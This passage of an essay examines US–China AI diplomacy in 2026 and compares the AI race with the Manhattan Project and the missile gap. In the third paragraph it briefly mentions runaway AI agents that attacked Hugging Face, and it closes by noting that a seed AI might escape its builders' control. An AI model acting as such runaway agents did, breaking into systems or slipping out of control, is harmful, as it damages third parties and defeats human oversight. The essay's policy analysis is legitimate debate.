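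The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and create a direct line for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Bessent later said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

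Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on a limit to military AI, under which people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so even if both sides honour it, each country remains free to build an ultra-AI as fast as it can. Bessent described the AI race and the limit on military AI as "two very different" matters.

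The incident line could still prevent a disaster. If runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack, and a prompt warning could stop Beijing from retaliating. But the published terms of the dialogue do not restrict chips, training runs or automated AI research, and they do not provide for inspectors, so a state determined to build the first seed AI could accept them all without slowing down. The modest terms suggest that neither government thinks the other is close to a decisive advantage, since a government that feared permanent subjugation would probably demand much more.

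### Two races against rivals who were behind

The United States has raced to build a weapon before because it overestimated a rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a full-scale project in June 1942. That month, the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Germany kept only a modest research programme. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

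In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience once the German threat had gone. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan, and nobody in charge treated the end of the German threat as a reason to stop.

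The "missile gap" was a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence judged that it could have 500 of these missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was already ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. When the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles, counting those under construction, and the United States had 1,054. The American build-up was one reason for this Soviet lead, but not the only one.

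Rendall and colleagues fear that something similar could happen with AI. China may not be racing now, but it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it is. They also compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The U.S. Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Ferguson also draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s, and hopes for a quick move to what came next, a détente based on arms control.

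AI differs from these cases in important ways. During the missile gap, nobody doubted what a nuclear missile could do, so better information about the Soviet Union was enough to correct the mistake. Governments today could be wrong about the intelligence explosion itself as well as about China, and satellite photographs can't show whether one will happen. But anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish, so Americans know much more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1958. They also know that they are ahead. Any mistake they are making today is more likely to be about what China intends than about what it has already built.

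The consequences of a mistake could also be worse. The mistaken belief in a missile gap left the United States with a large and expensive arsenal that it could control, but a country that builds a seed AI might not be able to control it.

The greatest difference may be that AI companies expect to profit from better models whatever China does. The United States would probably not have spent $2 billion on an atomic bomb in the middle of a war if it had not feared that Germany would build one. It might also have built fewer missiles if it had had an accurate picture of Soviet forces in 1958, but knowing China's intentions would not by itself persuade OpenAI to give up its automated researcher.
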